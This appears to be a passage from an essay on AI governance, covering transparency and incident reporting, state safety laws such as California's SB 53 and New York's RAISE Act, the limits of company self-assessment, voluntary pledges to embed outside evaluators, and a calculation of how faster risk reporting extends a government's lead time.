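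Their shared recommendations are mostly about finding out what is happening. Both groups supported transparency, audits and incident reports, and wanted governments to build the capacity to follow developments inside AI companies. They thought AI should not yet control critical systems, because nobody knows how to make it reliably do what people intend. They also agreed that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research within a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor support this monitoring even though they doubt such an acceleration will happen.

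By late 2026, governments had made some safety reporting compulsory. Williams and Freund report that 11 companies had followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, and that these frameworks had become a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws give officials more information than they had in 2024, but most of it comes from the companies.

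Outside checks had made less progress. Anthropic's February policy requires an independent review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has removed a significant amount from the published version. Williams and Freund say the company is effectively assessing itself. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that included outside auditors. The accord and both companies' promises are voluntary, so the companies could revise them as Anthropic revised its pledge.

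Embedded evaluators would be valuable even to people who think the danger is remote, because faster reporting would let a government wait for a stronger sign of danger without losing any time to prepare. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. If a government needs 12 months to prepare and might wait six months for a report, its effective lead time is 18 months. With a four-month doubling time, it has to set its trigger at about 4% of the level that matters. With monthly reports, the effective lead time is 13 months and the trigger can be at about 11%. This would work only if the evaluators could tell the government what they found without the AI developer's approval, which METR needed for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.
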